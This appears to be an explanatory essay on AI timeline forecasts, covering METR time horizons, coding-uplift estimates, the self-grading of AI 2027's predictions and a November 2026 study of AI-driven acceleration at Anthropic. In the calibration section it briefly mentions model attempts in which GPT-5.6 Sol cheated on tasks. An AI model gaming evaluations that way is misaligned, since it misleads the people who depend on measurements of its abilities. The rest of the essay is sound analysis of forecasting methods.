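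The AI Futures Model also fixes how the developer divides its computing power between training, experiments and automated coding. In GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, a planner instead chooses how much to invest, knowing in advance how automation will unfold. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will earn 300 if AI automates most work within ten years, and nothing otherwise. A planner who knows that this will happen builds the data centre at once, but an investor who thinks the chance is 25 per cent expects to earn only 75 and does not build it. Such a model can show what investment would be worthwhile if everyone knew the future, but it will tend to overstate how early cautious investors spend.

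### Calibrating to an unstable measurement

All these forecasts depend on METR's measurements, which have become harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The higher figure is 24 times the lower, or about four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, starting from one figure instead of the other shifts the forecast by about a year and a half. Adding this measurement to the historical series would also change the slope of the trend, which would move the date further.

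It is better to run the forecast once for each way of counting success and report how far apart the dates are. A modeller could instead enter a very large observation error in history matching, the method Scottish farm modellers used to discard poor candidates, but more testing would not average this error away, because it comes from a decision about what counts as success.

By August the forecasters had added two alternatives to time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One is the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simple version of the uplift method, (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. (Uplift −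 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

Present uplift is at least as hard to estimate as a time horizon. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With his other two values unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

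The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This is a weak reason because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, which also share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about computing power. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift values.

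### How the forecasters graded themselves

Nobody can yet score the predicted date of an automated coder, but AI 2027 also contained many predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. The overall multiplier was about 0.65.

Some of the scenario's predictions were close, such as its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion. Others were far off. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted increase.

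The overall score depends on the averaging method. The forecasters grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, and their median was 84 per cent. The forecasters rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities. Their choice is reasonable and lowered their own score, but another grader could have defended a different number.

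The time-horizon score shows more clearly why independent grading is better. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that the team had published. The forecasters regard the graph as an error and disclose both figures. But readers in 2025 had seen the graph, and an independent grader would probably have used it to score the forecast.

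A revised starting value can also distort a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast has AI's speed-up of research rising from 1.10 to 1.30, and the forecasters later estimate that it reached 1.13. The rise from 1.10 is 15 per cent of what they predicted. If they now think the speed-up started at 1.00, it rose by 0.13, which is 65 per cent. Similarly, one grader explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that the real prediction scored low mostly because of a change of mind about the level of the speed-up, not its rate of growth.

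In July the team added a note that the overall pace was "more like 75%", and in August it gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the first one, because the August grading dropped the 2025 predictions on computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one on SWE-bench. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but less sense for judging how well the forecasters did.

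The grades also measure the pace of one story, which was not any of its authors' median forecast. A score for the model would need to reflect the probability it gave to what happened. From August 2026, the forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date will not count against them if companies or governments deliberately slow down.

Some other AI forecasts have been scored independently. In a survey run by the forecasting group Sage, participants registered predictions at the end of 2024, and Sage later published the outcomes. One participant, writing on Planned Obsolescence, found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Because many people answered the same questions, the survey also allows comparisons between forecasters, which self-grading of a single scenario does not. Epoch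 AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam provides an outside check of AI 2027 by comparing forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performed on real tasks inside the companies. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and nine minutes long at Google. He estimates that the tasks in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long.

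This bears on whether METR's tasks can stand in for real research, as the timelines model assumed. It is not strictly a failed prediction, because the scenario predicted performance on METR-style tasks. Lifland had set his requirement at 10 years partly to allow for a gap between those tasks and real research. Naam also reports that time horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That is harder to interpret, because researchers may give AI more difficult work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

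### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores on the company's index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

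Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They cite METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. By this measure, the world was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this outcome a probability of less than 4 per cent.

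The forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such a system would make a developer's human researchers unnecessary. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent.

One of their new forecasts keeps only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. This resembles approximate Bayesian computation, which also discards draws inconsistent with an observation. The remaining histories have a median date of February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later.

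The filter can select only from histories that the model already contains. Few matched, and the forecasters ask why the model was wrong but reach no firm answer. If the model lacks an important mechanism, the surviving parameter values may be compensating for that. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations, which do not use the filter, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several rely on the same recent evidence from Anthropic, including what its staff say about their own productivity, so they are not independent confirmation.

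In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

The 1.7 figure combines a measured acceleration with a judgement about how much of it AI caused. If AI were responsible for 40 per cent of the acceleration instead of 80, its effect would be about 1.4, which would have been less surprising under the August model. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. Outsiders can't easily settle the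 question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.
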